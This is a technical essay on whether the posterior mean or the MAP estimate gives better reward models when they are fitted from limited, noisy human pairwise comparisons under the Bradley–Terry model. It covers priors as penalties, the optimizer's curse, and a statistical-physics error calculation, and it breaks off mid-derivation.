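# Posterior mean or posterior mode: estimating a reward from a limited number of noisy human comparisons

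## How a reward is fitted to human comparisons

A reward model is a function, learned from human judgments, that gives an answer or a behaviour a numerical score. Developers of language models rely on reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which of two answers is better. Comparing answers is also easier than writing an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

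The score has several uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training algorithm adjusts a language model so that its answers score higher. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, also lists filtering training data. In each case, an error in the score directly affects which answers or data are favored.

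Nearly all developers fit a reward model by searching for the one set of parameters that best accounts for the comparisons. A Bayesian alternative is to average over every plausible set of parameters, weighting each by its plausibility. The two procedures agree when there are plenty of comparisons, but can give quite different rewards when there are few.

### From one comparison to a likelihood

Suppose a person reads a prompt and two answers, A and B, and picks A. The usual assumption about that choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the probability that A wins to A's share of the two strengths combined. If the strength is e raised to the power of the reward r, the probability becomes

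P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator comparing two answers with equal rewards chooses either one with probability 0.5. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, the annotator chooses it with probability 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, with probability 0.95. The model therefore includes an assumption about noise, meaning how often people choose the worse answer, as well as about what they like. Real annotators depart from the model in several ways.

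If the choices are independent given the rewards, the probability of the dataset is the product of one such factor per comparison. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum, in which each comparison contributes the term −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The term is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by 1, and 1.31 when it trails by 1. It approaches zero as the lead grows but never reaches it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook with the same title as the survey, derives this term step by step and gives it as the standard training loss.

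The simplest useful reward is linear. A pretrained network turns the prompt and answer into a vector of d numbers, the features, and the reward is the inner product of those features with a weight vector w. Liu and colleagues list typical sizes: 768 features for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. Write xᵢ for the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected answer in comparison i. The negative log-likelihood of n comparisons is

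L(w) = Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−w·xᵢ)).

This is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences, without an intercept. The gradient of the loss is −Σᵢ (1 − σ(w·xᵢ)) xᵢ, so in gradient descent each comparison moves w along its own difference vector, in proportion to the probability that the current weights give to the option the person rejected. Comparisons that the weights already predict correctly and confidently barely change w.

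L depends only on differences in reward, so we can learn only differences. Adding 5 to every reward leaves L unchanged, and so does adding a different constant for each prompt, because both answers in a pair share the prompt. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) calls this freedom a prompt-only offset. An answer that scores 4 on one prompt therefore isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another. More data of the same kind would not help. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) cites a proof that even knowing the choice probabilities exactly determines the totals people compare only up to an additive constant. The data also determine the size of the rewards only relative to the noise. If people choose A over B with probability σ(β(r(A) − r(B))), doubling β and halving every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

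With a finite dataset, there can also be directions in weight space at right angles to every xᵢ. Moving the weights along such a direction leaves L unchanged, so something other than the comparisons has to determine the weights there.

### Prior, posterior and the estimates drawn from them

Maximum likelihood chooses the weights that make the observed comparisons most probable, with no other consideration:

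w(ML) = the w that minimises L(w).

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) describes maximum likelihood as the most common algorithm in RLHF. However, the loss it minimizes may have no minimum. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first option with the second 1,000 times, and with the third only once. The loss keeps falling as the estimated reward of the winner of that single comparison rises further above the loser's, so maximum likelihood makes the gap infinite. With probability 0.27 the third option wins, and its estimated reward is then infinitely higher than the first's, even though the first option is the best.

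A prior prevents this. The prior p(w) is the assumed distribution of the weights before any comparison, and Bayes' rule combines it with the likelihood to give the posterior, the distribution of the weights after the comparisons:

p(w | data) = p(w) exp(−L(w)) / Z, where Z = ∫ p(w) exp(−L(w)) dw.

The MAP estimate (for "maximum a posteriori") is the posterior's mode, the single most probable point:

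w(MAP) = the w that minimises L(w) − log p(w).

The posterior mean is the average over the whole distribution:

w(mean) = ∫ w p(w | data) dw.

For a linear reward, averaging the weights over the posterior gives the same result as averaging the rewards. This is not true for a neural network, where the useful quantity is each answer's average reward over the posterior. The posterior predictive probability instead averages the probability of the human's choice, ∫ σ(w·x) p(w | data) dw. Because σ is nonlinear, this differs from the probability at the average weights.

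Finding the MAP estimate requires only a minimisation that does not involve Z, while computing the posterior mean requires an integral over d dimensions. Much of the MAP estimate's popularity comes from this difference in computation.

A case small enough to work out exactly shows how the estimates separate. Take one feature, one comparison with x = 1, and a normal prior on w centred at zero. Maximum likelihood gives infinity. The other estimates depend on how wide the prior is:

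| Prior standard deviation | MAP estimate | Posterior mean | Chance of the same choice again, at the MAP estimate | The same chance, averaged over the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 3.36 | 7.85 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The posterior mean and mode are nearly the same with the narrow prior. With the wide prior, a single human choice nearly rules out large negative weights but leaves open how large a positive weight might be. The posterior therefore has a long tail of positive weights, which puts the mean well above the mode.

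### Penalties as priors

Anyone who adds a penalty to L(w) can read it as a prior. Suppose each weight has an independent normal prior with mean zero and variance τ². Then −log p(w) equals ‖w‖² / (2τ²) plus a constant, so the MAP estimate minimises

L(w) + (λ/2) ‖w‖², with λ = 1/τ².

A squared penalty is thus a Gaussian prior, and a stronger penalty means a narrower one. If each weight instead has a Laplace prior, with density proportional to exp(−|wⱼ| / b), the MAP estimate minimises

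L(w) + (1/b) Σⱼ |wⱼ|,

which is the absolute-value penalty of the lasso. This penalty can set some weights to exactly zero. The posterior mean under the same Laplace prior does not do that, so sparsity comes from taking the mode and not from the prior alone.

*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) subtracts λ‖θ‖²/2 from the log-likelihood and calls the result a maximum likelihood estimate, but by the definitions above it is a MAP estimate with prior variance 1/λ. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a squared penalty to fit Bradley–Terry scores to a few attempts at the same programming task. With so few attempts, the penalty is necessary because an attempt that won all its comparisons would otherwise get an infinite score.

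Not every penalty is a believable prior. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, trains several small networks with a penalty of (λ/d) times the squared distance from their initial weights. This penalty has the form of a Gaussian prior centred on those weights, but its implied variance depends on the number of comparisons, n. The loss is averaged over comparisons, and rescaling the average to a sum gives a variance of d / (2nλ). With λ fixed, the implied prior narrows as data arrive, whereas a real prior cannot depend on how many comparisons will follow it. It is therefore better to treat such a penalty as regularization whose strength people tune on held-out data. *RewardUQ* also penalises the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, which fixes the offset that comparisons leave undetermined.

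### What developers do in 2025 and 2026

The usual recipe is to take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with a linear layer that outputs a single number, and train it on the Bradley–Terry loss. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of human comparisons, comes with reward models of this type built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Most recipes train all the network's parameters, so the features change along with w and the problem is no longer logistic regression.

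According to the textbook, reward models are most commonly trained for only one pass over the data, or one epoch, to avoid overfitting. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports training a 72-billion-parameter reward model for one epoch after longer schedules did worse, and *RLBFF* (2025) uses one epoch because Bradley–Terry models are known to overfit beyond it. The practice dates back at least to OpenAI's InstructGPT work of 2022, where, according to Zhu and colleagues, the loss on held-out comparisons could rise after the first epoch. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a Chinese reasoning model, also describes a single epoch, over 66,000 pairs. Another language model labeled those pairs, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear winner, which removed many of the close calls for which the Bradley–Terry model predicts the noisiest labels.

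Reward models are usually trained for one epoch, and some evidence supports this custom, but there are exceptions. *CRISP* (2026) trains for two epochs, and Malik and colleagues found that training for more than one can help.

The loss usually has no explicit penalty. AdamW, the optimiser in many of these recipes, can shrink every weight slightly toward zero at each step, but the effect is tiny. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, train on up to 300,000 comparisons in batches of 600, which makes 500 steps, at a learning rate of 0.00001. With PyTorch's default decay of 0.01, those 500 steps would shrink a weight by about 0.005 percent.

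Most of the restraint comes from stopping training early. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of early stopping in the linear case. When some weight vector fits every training label, gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit while their direction converges. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 parameters, the error on new data was small at a suitable stopping time and grew as training continued toward a perfect fit. Wu and colleagues also prove that, for smooth convex problems, early-stopped weights differ from the weights that a squared penalty would give by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415 in length and by at most 45 degrees in direction.

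In this sense the current recipe is "MAP-style". It returns one set of parameters, its loss is a log-likelihood, and a short run from pretrained weights keeps the result near its starting point, roughly as a Gaussian prior centred there would. (How far pretrained weights deserve to count as a prior is a separate matter.)

Training a reward model is not strictly MAP estimation, because nobody has written down a prior and the training run does not reach the minimum of any objective. The strength of the regularization depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, which developers choose by held-out performance or by custom. The theorem also allows a 45-degree difference in direction, which is large, and it covers only convex problems, while fine-tuning a neural network is not convex. So a proof that the posterior mean beats the MAP estimate does not by itself show that the posterior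 mean beats a well-tuned reward model.

### Comparisons per parameter

How much the choice between posterior mean and mode matters depends on α = n/d, the number of comparisons divided by the number of parameters. If d stays fixed while n grows, and the comparisons cover every direction, the posterior narrows to a nearly symmetric peak around the true weights. Its mean and mode then nearly coincide, so it makes sense to use whichever is easier to compute. When α is moderate or small, the posterior stays wide however large n is, because each added parameter brings its own uncertainty. If α is at most 1 and the difference vectors are linearly independent, some w fits all the comparisons perfectly, and the maximum likelihood estimate diverges.

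α, the number of comparisons per parameter, depends heavily on what counts as a parameter. *OR Else* (2026) freezes a small Llama model and trains a two-layer head of about one million parameters on 8,000 pairs, so α is about 0.008. With a linear head on the Llama model's 2,048 features, α would be about 3.9.

Aouad and colleagues use both approaches in one paper. In their proofs, the reward that guides the choice of answers is the posterior mean of each answer's true reward given the comparisons. In their experiments, the reward is a network trained for one pass. This is a point estimate, which is also what nearly all other work uses. When α is not large, does the posterior mean give a better reward than the mode?

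## What the posterior mean and the posterior mode are each optimal for

Whether one estimate is better than another depends on the loss, a function that measures how bad it is to report a when the truth is w. In Bayesian decision theory, the best estimate is the one with the lowest average loss over the posterior. The posterior mean and the MAP estimate are best under different losses.

### Squared error

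Write m for the posterior mean and a for any other estimate computed from the same comparisons. Splitting w − a into (w − m) + (m − a) and squaring gives

E‖w − a‖² = E‖w − m‖² + ‖m − a‖² + 2 (m − a)·E[w − m],

where E averages over the posterior. The last term is zero because m is the average of w. The first term does not depend on a, and the second is smallest when a = m. The posterior mean therefore has the lowest expected squared error for every dataset, and so also on average over datasets.

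The same identity gives the cost of any alternative. Using the MAP estimate adds exactly the squared distance between the mode and the mean.

The posterior mean remains optimal when errors in some directions count more than errors in others. Pereyra (2016) notes in *Revisiting maximum-a-posteriori estimation in log-concave models* that it is optimal for every loss of the form (w − a)ᵀQ(w − a) with Q positive definite. In the linear model, the squared error in reward differences, averaged over a population of answer pairs, has this form, with Q equal to the average of xxᵀ. The posterior mean is therefore the best estimate for any such population. Other kinds of loss have other optimal estimates. For example, the posterior median of a single reward minimizes its expected absolute error.

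### Objectives that need only the mean reward

Most developers care less about the weights than about the answers a language model gives after training on the reward. In RLHF, the usual objective for a policy π (here, the model's distribution over answers) is

J(π, r) = E_π[r(answer)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL term measures how far π has moved from a reference model, usually the model before RLHF, and β sets the size of the penalty. If r is uncertain, we can average J over the posterior. The reward appears only in the first term, and linearly, so

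E[J(π, r)] = E_π[r̄(answer)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = J(π, r̄),

where r̄ is each answer's posterior mean reward. The policy that does best on average over all plausible rewards is therefore the policy that does best for r̄. The rest of the posterior makes no difference. Likewise, in best-of-n sampling, the answer with the highest r̄ has the highest expected reward of those on offer.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proved this for sequential decisions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, whereas RLHF uses comparisons. For a fixed policy in an environment with finitely many states, the value vector is V = (I − γT)⁻¹R, where T contains the policy's transition probabilities and γ discounts later rewards. V is linear in R, so a policy's average value over the posterior equals its value under the average reward. So the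 policy that is optimal for the average reward has the highest average value from every starting state. The paper states the theorem for every p-norm of the shortfalls from the optimal values across states, but linearity proves it only for their sum. Under the Euclidean norm, another policy can have a lower average loss if its shortfalls in different states occur under the same reward functions.

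The argument for the posterior mean fails when the objective is not linear in the reward, as with risk aversion. Suppose answer A has a certain reward of 1, while answer B has an equal chance of 4 or −1. B has the higher mean, 1.5, but someone who wants the highest fifth percentile would choose A, and needs to know the spread of the posterior to do so. Clipping or squashing rewards also makes the objective nonlinear, so the rewards must be transformed before they are averaged. Choosing which pair to show people next also requires the spread, because a comparison is worth collecting only if its result is uncertain.

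In a neural network, the reward at the average weights can be far from r̄. For example, a network with two hidden units that computes v₁·max(0, u₁x) + v₂·max(0, u₂x) outputs x when u₁ = v₁ = 1 and u₂ = v₂ = −1. Swapping the two units changes the weights but not the output. Averaging the two sets of weights makes every weight zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every x, even though the average of the two networks' outputs is x.

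### Three wins out of three

Suppose the prior on the reward difference δ between A and B is N(0,1), and A beats B in all three comparisons. The posterior density is proportional to σ(δ)³ exp(−δ²/2). The estimates are:

| Method | Reward difference | Chance that A wins again |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | infinite | 1 |
| MAP estimate | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Posterior mean | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Posterior predictive probability | – | 0.69 |

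The slope of the log posterior is zero at the mode, so the mode satisfies δ = 3(1 − σ(δ)). The slope also averages to zero over the posterior, so the mean satisfies a similar equation, E[δ] = 3(1 − E[σ(δ)]). Here E[δ] is 0.92 and E[σ(δ)] is 0.69, which satisfy the equation up to rounding. Burger and Lucka (2014), in *Maximum-A-Posteriori Estimates in Linear Inverse Problems with Log-concave Priors*, derive the corresponding condition for measurements with Gaussian noise.

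In this example, the choice between mean and mode hardly matters. The two estimates differ by 0.04 and the posterior standard deviation is about 0.80, so using the mode instead of the mean raises the expected squared error by about 0.3 percent. A large gap would require either a much wider prior or many parameters whose small differences add up.

The averaged prediction is lower than the prediction at the averaged parameter because σ flattens as the reward difference δ grows, so large positive values of δ raise the average of δ more than they raise the average of σ(δ). Someone scoring answers should use 0.92, but the probability of another win is 0.69. No single standard estimate gives both. Getting 0.69 from σ requires an input of 0.81, which is below both the mean and the mode.

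The mode also depends on how we parameterize the problem. With the same prior and the same three wins, the posterior over the probability p = σ(δ) has its mode at p = 0.77, while the mode of the posterior over δ corresponds to p = 0.71. The two posteriors contain the same information, and the posterior mean of p is 0.69 whichever one we use to compute it.

### Selecting the highest score

Selecting the highest score favors answers whose scores are too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analysed this effect in business decisions. Suppose each option's estimate is unbiased. Let k be the option with the highest estimate and m the option that is truly best. Then

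estimate(k) − value(k) ≥ estimate(m) − value(k) ≥ estimate(m) − value(m).

The last quantity averages to zero, so the first averages to at least zero. On average, then, the selected option is no better than its estimate, and it is worse if there is any chance of choosing wrongly.

The disappointment grows with the number of options. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's examples with equally good options and independent normal errors. The average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options and 1.54 with ten. With thirty it is about two, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post. Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but less than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose values are one standard deviation apart, they originally gave 0.22,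 then corrected it to 0.54 in 2007 after a reader found an error in their simulation.

Positively correlated errors also reduce the disappointment. This matters for a linear reward model, where all the errors come from the same mistaken weights, so similar answers have similar errors.

The posterior mean avoids the curse if the prior and the noise model are correct. Given the comparisons, the answer s with the highest r̄ is fixed, so its expected true reward is r̄(s) by definition and its expected disappointment is zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives this proof and also shows that selecting by posterior mean yields, on average, at least as high a true value as selecting by the raw estimates.

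*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a paper on AI systems that choose among proposed improvements to themselves, gives a formula for the correction. Suppose true rewards have variance 1 and each measurement adds independent noise of variance 1. Half the variance of the measured scores then comes from differences in true reward, so the posterior mean halves each score's deviation from the mean. The best of ten measured scores is on average 2.18 above the mean of all the scores, and the posterior mean correctly predicts that the answer's true reward is on average 1.09 above it.

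Halving every deviation leaves the order unchanged, so in this case the correction improves the prediction without changing the choice. The choice can change when some scores are noisier than others. If the true variance is still 1 and the prior mean is still zero, a score of 2 with noise variance 3 shrinks to 0.5, while a score of 1 with noise variance 0.25 shrinks only to 0.8, so the second answer ranks first.

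A point fit has no such guarantee and can err in either direction. Maximum likelihood gives an infinite lead after three wins. The MAP estimate of the lead is 0.88, which is slightly too low because the posterior mean is 0.92. MAP also shrinks the scores, though not by exactly the right amount. The optimizer's curse is therefore a strong argument against an unpenalised fit but a much weaker one against a MAP estimate with a sensible prior.

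The guarantee also depends on the prior. If the assumed prior is wider than the true spread of rewards, the posterior mean shrinks the scores too little and some of the curse remains. *Whether or Where?* (2026), a paper on best-of-n selection, cites earlier findings that optimising a reward model can raise its predicted reward while true utility falls. That could not happen on average if the scores were posterior means under a correct prior and noise model, because a larger pool of answers would raise the highest r̄ and the expected true reward equally.

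### Choi and Kim's case for the mode

Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue for the posterior mode, or MAP estimate, over the posterior mean. The mean averages over every reward function, including infinitely many under which the expert's behaviour would have been wrong, so it can imply a policy that contradicts the data. They consider the MAP estimate more robust because it is a single reward function with high posterior probability.

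Their example is a chain of five states with true rewards 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The first action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the second always returns to the first state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy, which the expert follows, is to choose the first action everywhere. The learner knows the three middle rewards and has to infer the two at the ends, both between 0 and 1. With normal priors centred on the true values with variance 1, the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward wrongly chooses the second action in the first state, while the MAP reward gives the right policy. With a uniform prior, the policy from the mean is wrong in two states and the one from MAP is still right.

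This result is not a counterexample to Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, which concerns average performance when the true reward comes from the posterior. Choi and Kim test one fixed reward, and their choice of reward also favors the mode. Within the limits of 0 and 1, their normal priors have modes exactly at the true values, 0.1 and 1, but means of about 0.47 and 0.54. They describe the prior mean as equal to the true reward, which ignores those limits. With the uniform prior, the likelihood is highest when the end rewards are 0 and 1, which is also close to the truth.

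The posterior mean can be inconsistent with the data only because the assumed noise model, a softmax over action values, allows the expert to make mistakes. Choi and Kim's condition for a policy to be optimal is a set of linear inequalities in the reward, so the rewards that satisfy it form a convex region. If the learner assumed that the expert never errs, the whole posterior would lie in this region, and so would its mean. If the expert does make mistakes, a policy that departs from some of the observed actions may be the better one. In the example the expert makes none, so the noise model is wrong.

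Choi and Kim also ran experiments in grid worlds, with ten training sets of ten trajectories each. They drew the true weights from a Gaussian and tested both that Gaussian and a uniform distribution as the prior. Each cell below lists the result for the posterior mean first and MAP second, and lower is better.

| Prior and measure | 36 weights | 64 weights | 144 weights | 256 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
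| True prior, distance from true weights | 0.86 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.94 | 1.36 / 1.30 | 1.71 / 1.62 |
| True prior, value lost by the policy | 2.21 / 0.16 | 0.50 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.45 | 0.90 / 0.77 |
| Uniform prior, distance from true weights | 3.27 / 4.45 | 3.78 / 5.68 | 5.67 / 8.46 | 7.89 / 10.50 |
| Uniform prior, value lost by the policy | 1.38 / 0.13 | 0.35 / 1.63 | 0.80 / 0.57 | 2.24 / 1.34 |

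Choi and Kim's claim that MAP was consistently better on both measures holds with the correct prior but not with the uniform prior. With the uniform prior, the posterior mean came closer to the true weights in all four settings, and its policy lost less value in one of them.

The rows for the true prior still need an explanation, because an exact posterior mean should have the lower expected squared error there. At least two of the theorem's conditions did not hold. The likelihood assumed softmax mistakes, but the expert acted optimally. The "posterior mean" was also an average of samples from a Markov chain, which took much longer to converge than the search for the mode, and Choi and Kim report no results from it for the two largest problems. In addition, there were only ten training sets. The experiments don't separate these causes, but they show that MAP can outperform the posterior mean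 in practice when the noise model is wrong and sampling is hard.

Results from a simulated car race support the same conclusion. For an expert who likes speed, both methods overestimated the weight on high speed. Its true value was 0.10, but the posterior mean was 0.32 and the MAP estimate was 0.29. The small difference between the two estimates had a large effect on behaviour. The expert took 20.4 steps on average to reach the goal, while the MAP policy took 24.8 and the policy from the posterior mean took 33.0. For a slower expert, both methods recovered the right policy.

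Ramachandran and Amir objected to MAP because posteriors in inverse reinforcement learning usually have several peaks, so the highest one may not be representative. This objection doesn't apply to a linear reward with Bradley–Terry comparisons and a Gaussian prior, because that posterior has a single peak.

### A loss for which the mode is optimal

Textbooks often justify the MAP estimate with a loss of 0 if the estimate is within some small distance of the truth and 1 otherwise. They argue that the best estimate approaches the mode as that distance shrinks to zero. According to Pereyra, this holds for every log-concave posterior, meaning one whose logarithm is a concave function, and the Bradley–Terry posterior with a Gaussian prior is log-concave. Bassett and Deride (2016), in *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators*, show that it can fail for other posteriors. Their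 counterexample is a density with a sharp peak at zero and infinitely many narrow, flat-topped bumps, each slightly lower than the peak. At arbitrarily small distances, some bump contains more probability than the peak does, so the best estimates do not converge to zero. Bassett and Deride also give a condition on the density that rules such cases out.

Even where it holds, the 0–1 loss is a poor reason to use the mode, because it treats a near miss and a huge error alike. Burger and Lucka found a more sensible loss for problems with Gaussian noise, and Pereyra extended the idea to smooth posteriors that are strongly log-concave, which includes the Bradley–Terry case with a Gaussian prior. Let φ(w) = L(w) + ‖w‖²/(2τ²), the function that the MAP estimate minimises. The Bregman divergence

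D(a, w) = φ(a) − φ(w) − ∇φ(w)·(a − w)

is the height of φ at a above its tangent at w. To find its posterior average, note that ∇φ(w) averages to zero. The only part that still depends on a is φ(a), so the MAP estimate minimises the expected divergence. Pereyra also proves that if a and w change places, the optimal estimate is the posterior mean.

For Bradley–Terry comparisons, the divergence works out to

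D(a, w) = ‖a − w‖²/(2τ²) + Σᵢ KL(σ(w·xᵢ) ‖ σ(a·xᵢ)).

The first term is the squared error of the weights. Each KL term is the expected extra log loss from predicting one comparison with a when w is true. The MAP estimate is therefore a compromise between estimating the weights well and predicting choices well. After three wins, minimizing only the squared error would give 0.92, minimizing only the log loss would give 0.81, and the MAP estimate is 0.88.

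This loss is reasonable, but it isn't the one that matters for a reward model, because the KL terms cover only pairs that people have already compared and a reward model has to score new answers. The loss also changes with the dataset. Burger and Lucka defend a loss that depends on the prior, arguing that people choose a prior to capture the features they care about. Their examples are images, where placing edges and spots correctly can matter more than getting the brightness right. In one deblurring test, the MAP image was close to the truth, while the posterior mean merged some of the spots. But they note that none of their true images resembled a typical draw from the assumed prior, so, as in Choi and Kim's chain, the mode did well where the Bayesian assumptions were wrong.

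### Posterior means that are also penalised fits

*Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?* (Gribonval, 2011) shows that when a signal is observed with white Gaussian noise, the posterior mean under any prior is also a penalised least-squares fit. The penalty is generally not the negative logarithm of that prior, so the same fit is also a MAP estimate for a different prior. The form of the calculation therefore doesn't show which estimate someone has computed. *Reconciling “priors” & “priors” without prejudice?* (Gribonval and Machart, 2013) extends the result to linear problems with correlated Gaussian noise.

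Human choices are binary, so these theorems do not cover them directly, although a smoothed loss can reproduce the posterior mean when there are many comparisons and many parameters. In the three-wins example, fitting with a prior variance of 1.08 instead of the true value of 1 moves the mode from 0.88 to exactly the posterior mean. After a single win, the required variance is 1.04, so no single squared penalty matches the posterior mean on every dataset, but one slightly weaker than the true prior implies gets close in both cases. Tuning the regularization on held-out data could find such a penalty without computing a posterior. Because the tuning could always choose the MAP penalty, the posterior mean's advantage over the best-tuned squared penalty is at most its advantage over the MAP estimate.

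## How the error at a finite number of comparisons per parameter is calculated

Using the MAP estimate instead of the posterior mean adds the squared distance between the two to the expected error. With one parameter and three comparisons, that added 0.3 percent. A reward model can have thousands of parameters, and calculating the distance directly would require an integral over that many dimensions. Physicists had the same problem with disordered magnets, where huge numbers of atoms interact with random strengths, and they developed methods to calculate the typical behaviour of such a magnet without solving any particular one. The same methods give the typical error of both estimates as a function of α.

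### The assumptions

Let x be the features of answer A minus those of answer B, where a coin toss decides which answer counts as A. Let y be +1 if the person chooses A and −1 if the person chooses B. The calculation rests on five assumptions:

1. The reward is linear in d known features, so only the d weights are unknown.
2. The true weights are independent draws from one prior with mean zero and variance τ², and the learner knows this prior.
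3. The entries of each x are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance γ/d.
4. Given the true reward differences z = w·x, the choices are independent and follow a noise model P(y | z) that the learner knows.
5. n and d both go to infinity while α = n/d stays fixed.

In assumption 3, γ is the expected squared length of x. Dividing by d keeps the variance of reward differences at γτ² as d grows. Under the Bradley–Terry model, P(y | z) = σ(yz), so γτ² also determines how noisy the choices are. If γτ² = 1, people choose the better answer about 67 percent of the time.

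Assumption 4 allows many other noise models, including numerical ratings with Gaussian errors, but the learner must use the correct one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, advises treating the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation to a more complex feedback process.

The two measures of error are q, the expected squared error per weight, and the share of new pairs that the estimated weights rank in the wrong order. This share is θ/π, where θ is the angle between the estimated and the true weights. In the plane that contains both vectors, a random Gaussian x is equally likely to point in any direction, and the two rewards disagree about the better answer in a fraction θ/π of those directions. *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) gives this formula in terms of the overlap, the cosine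 of θ.

### One distribution with an adjustable temperature

Write E(w) = L(w) − log p(w) for the function that the MAP estimate minimises. Physicists would call it an energy and study the Gibbs distribution

P_T(w) = exp(−E(w)/T) / Z,

where T is a temperature and Z makes the probabilities integrate to 1. At T = 1 this is exactly the posterior, so its average is the posterior mean. As T falls to zero, the distribution concentrates on the point with the lowest energy, which is the MAP estimate. Mozeika, Sheikh and colleagues (2021), in *Exact results on high-dimensional linear regression via statistical physics*, use this device to treat both estimates together. In the three-wins example, the average of the distribution is 0.92 at T = 1 and approaches 0.88 as T approaches zero.

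A single calculation that keeps T as a variable therefore covers both estimates. The temperature T is only a mathematical device and is unrelated to the sampling temperature of a language model.

### The replica calculation

We calculate log Z because its derivatives give averages over the distribution. For example, if we add a term h·w to the exponent, the derivative of log Z with respect to h, taken at h = 0, is the average of w. At T = 1, Z is the probability that the prior and the noise model together assign to the choices people made.

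Z depends on the dataset, but (log Z)/d hardly varies between datasets when d is large, much as the average of many dice rolls hardly varies. Its mean over all possible datasets is therefore close to its value for nearly every dataset. We have to average log Z rather than Z because rare datasets with an enormous Z can dominate the average of Z.

Averages of logarithms are hard to calculate, while averages of powers are often easy. The replica method uses the identity

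log Z = limit of (Z^r − 1)/r as r → 0.

With Z = 2 and r = 0.01, for instance, the right-hand side is 0.6956, and log 2 is 0.6931. When r is a whole number, Z^r is an integral over r separate copies of the weights, called replicas:

Z^r = ∫ exp(−[E(w¹) + … + E(w^r)]/T) dw¹ … dw^r.

All the copies share the same comparisons. For a given x, each of the r copies gives a reward difference, as do the true weights. Because x is Gaussian, these r + 1 differences are jointly Gaussian, and their covariances are γ times the inner products of the weight vectors divided by d. Averaging over the comparisons therefore removes the individual features and leaves only the inner products, so a few numbers replace the r × d weights.

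The averaged integrand has the form exp(d × a function of the inner products). When d is large, the inner products that maximise this function dominate the integral, so we can maximise over a few numbers instead of integrating over very many weights.

The maximisation becomes manageable if we assume replica symmetry, meaning that all copies are equivalent. Every copy then has the same squared length, the same inner product with every other copy, and the same inner product with the true weights. This describes a distribution that forms a single cloud, in which any two random draws are equally far apart. The assumption can fail when the energy has many separate valleys, because two draws may then fall in the same valley or in different ones. *Statistical mechanics of high-dimensional inference* (Advani and Ganguli, 2016) applies it to convex losses and penalties, where there is only one valley.

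The final step lets r go to zero in a formula that holds for whole numbers of copies. This step is not guaranteed to be valid, and the method also exchanges the order of the limits in r and d. Physicists trusted the results for decades because they agreed with simulations, and mathematicians later proved many of them by other methods.

After these steps the d weights no longer interact. The average of log Z splits into two parts, one for estimating a single weight and one for learning from a single comparison. Each part depends on a quantity determined by the other.

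### The two equations for the posterior mean

A rough argument without replicas shows where the coupling comes from. Each comparison gives very little information about a single weight, because the feature difference for that weight has a typical size of only √(γ/d). But information from independent comparisons adds up. If J is the information that one choice gives about the reward difference, n comparisons give a total information of n × (γ/d) × J = αγJ about the weight. By the central limit theorem, the comparisons together act like one measurement of the weight with Gaussian noise of variance 1/(αγJ).

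J in turn depends on how precisely the other weights have been estimated. If they are uncertain, a person's choice of A could be due to this weight or to the others, so it gives less information about this weight.

Advani and Ganguli (2016), in *An equivalence between high dimensional Bayes optimal inference and M-estimation*, give the resulting equations for a general noise model:

q = mmse(v)

v = 1 / (αγ J(γq))

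The symbols are:

- q is the expected squared error of the posterior mean, per weight.
- v is the variance of the Gaussian noise through which the learner in effect sees each weight.
- mmse(v) is the lowest possible expected squared error in estimating one weight w₀, drawn from the prior, from the single number w₀ + √v·u, where u is a standard normal variable. The best estimate is the posterior mean E[w₀ | w₀ + √v·u].
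- α and γ are the constants from assumptions 5 and 3.
- J(s) is the average Fisher information in one choice when the learner predicts a reward difference of η and the true difference is η plus Gaussian uncertainty of variance s. In the second equation s = γq, the variance that the errors in the weights cause in a reward difference.

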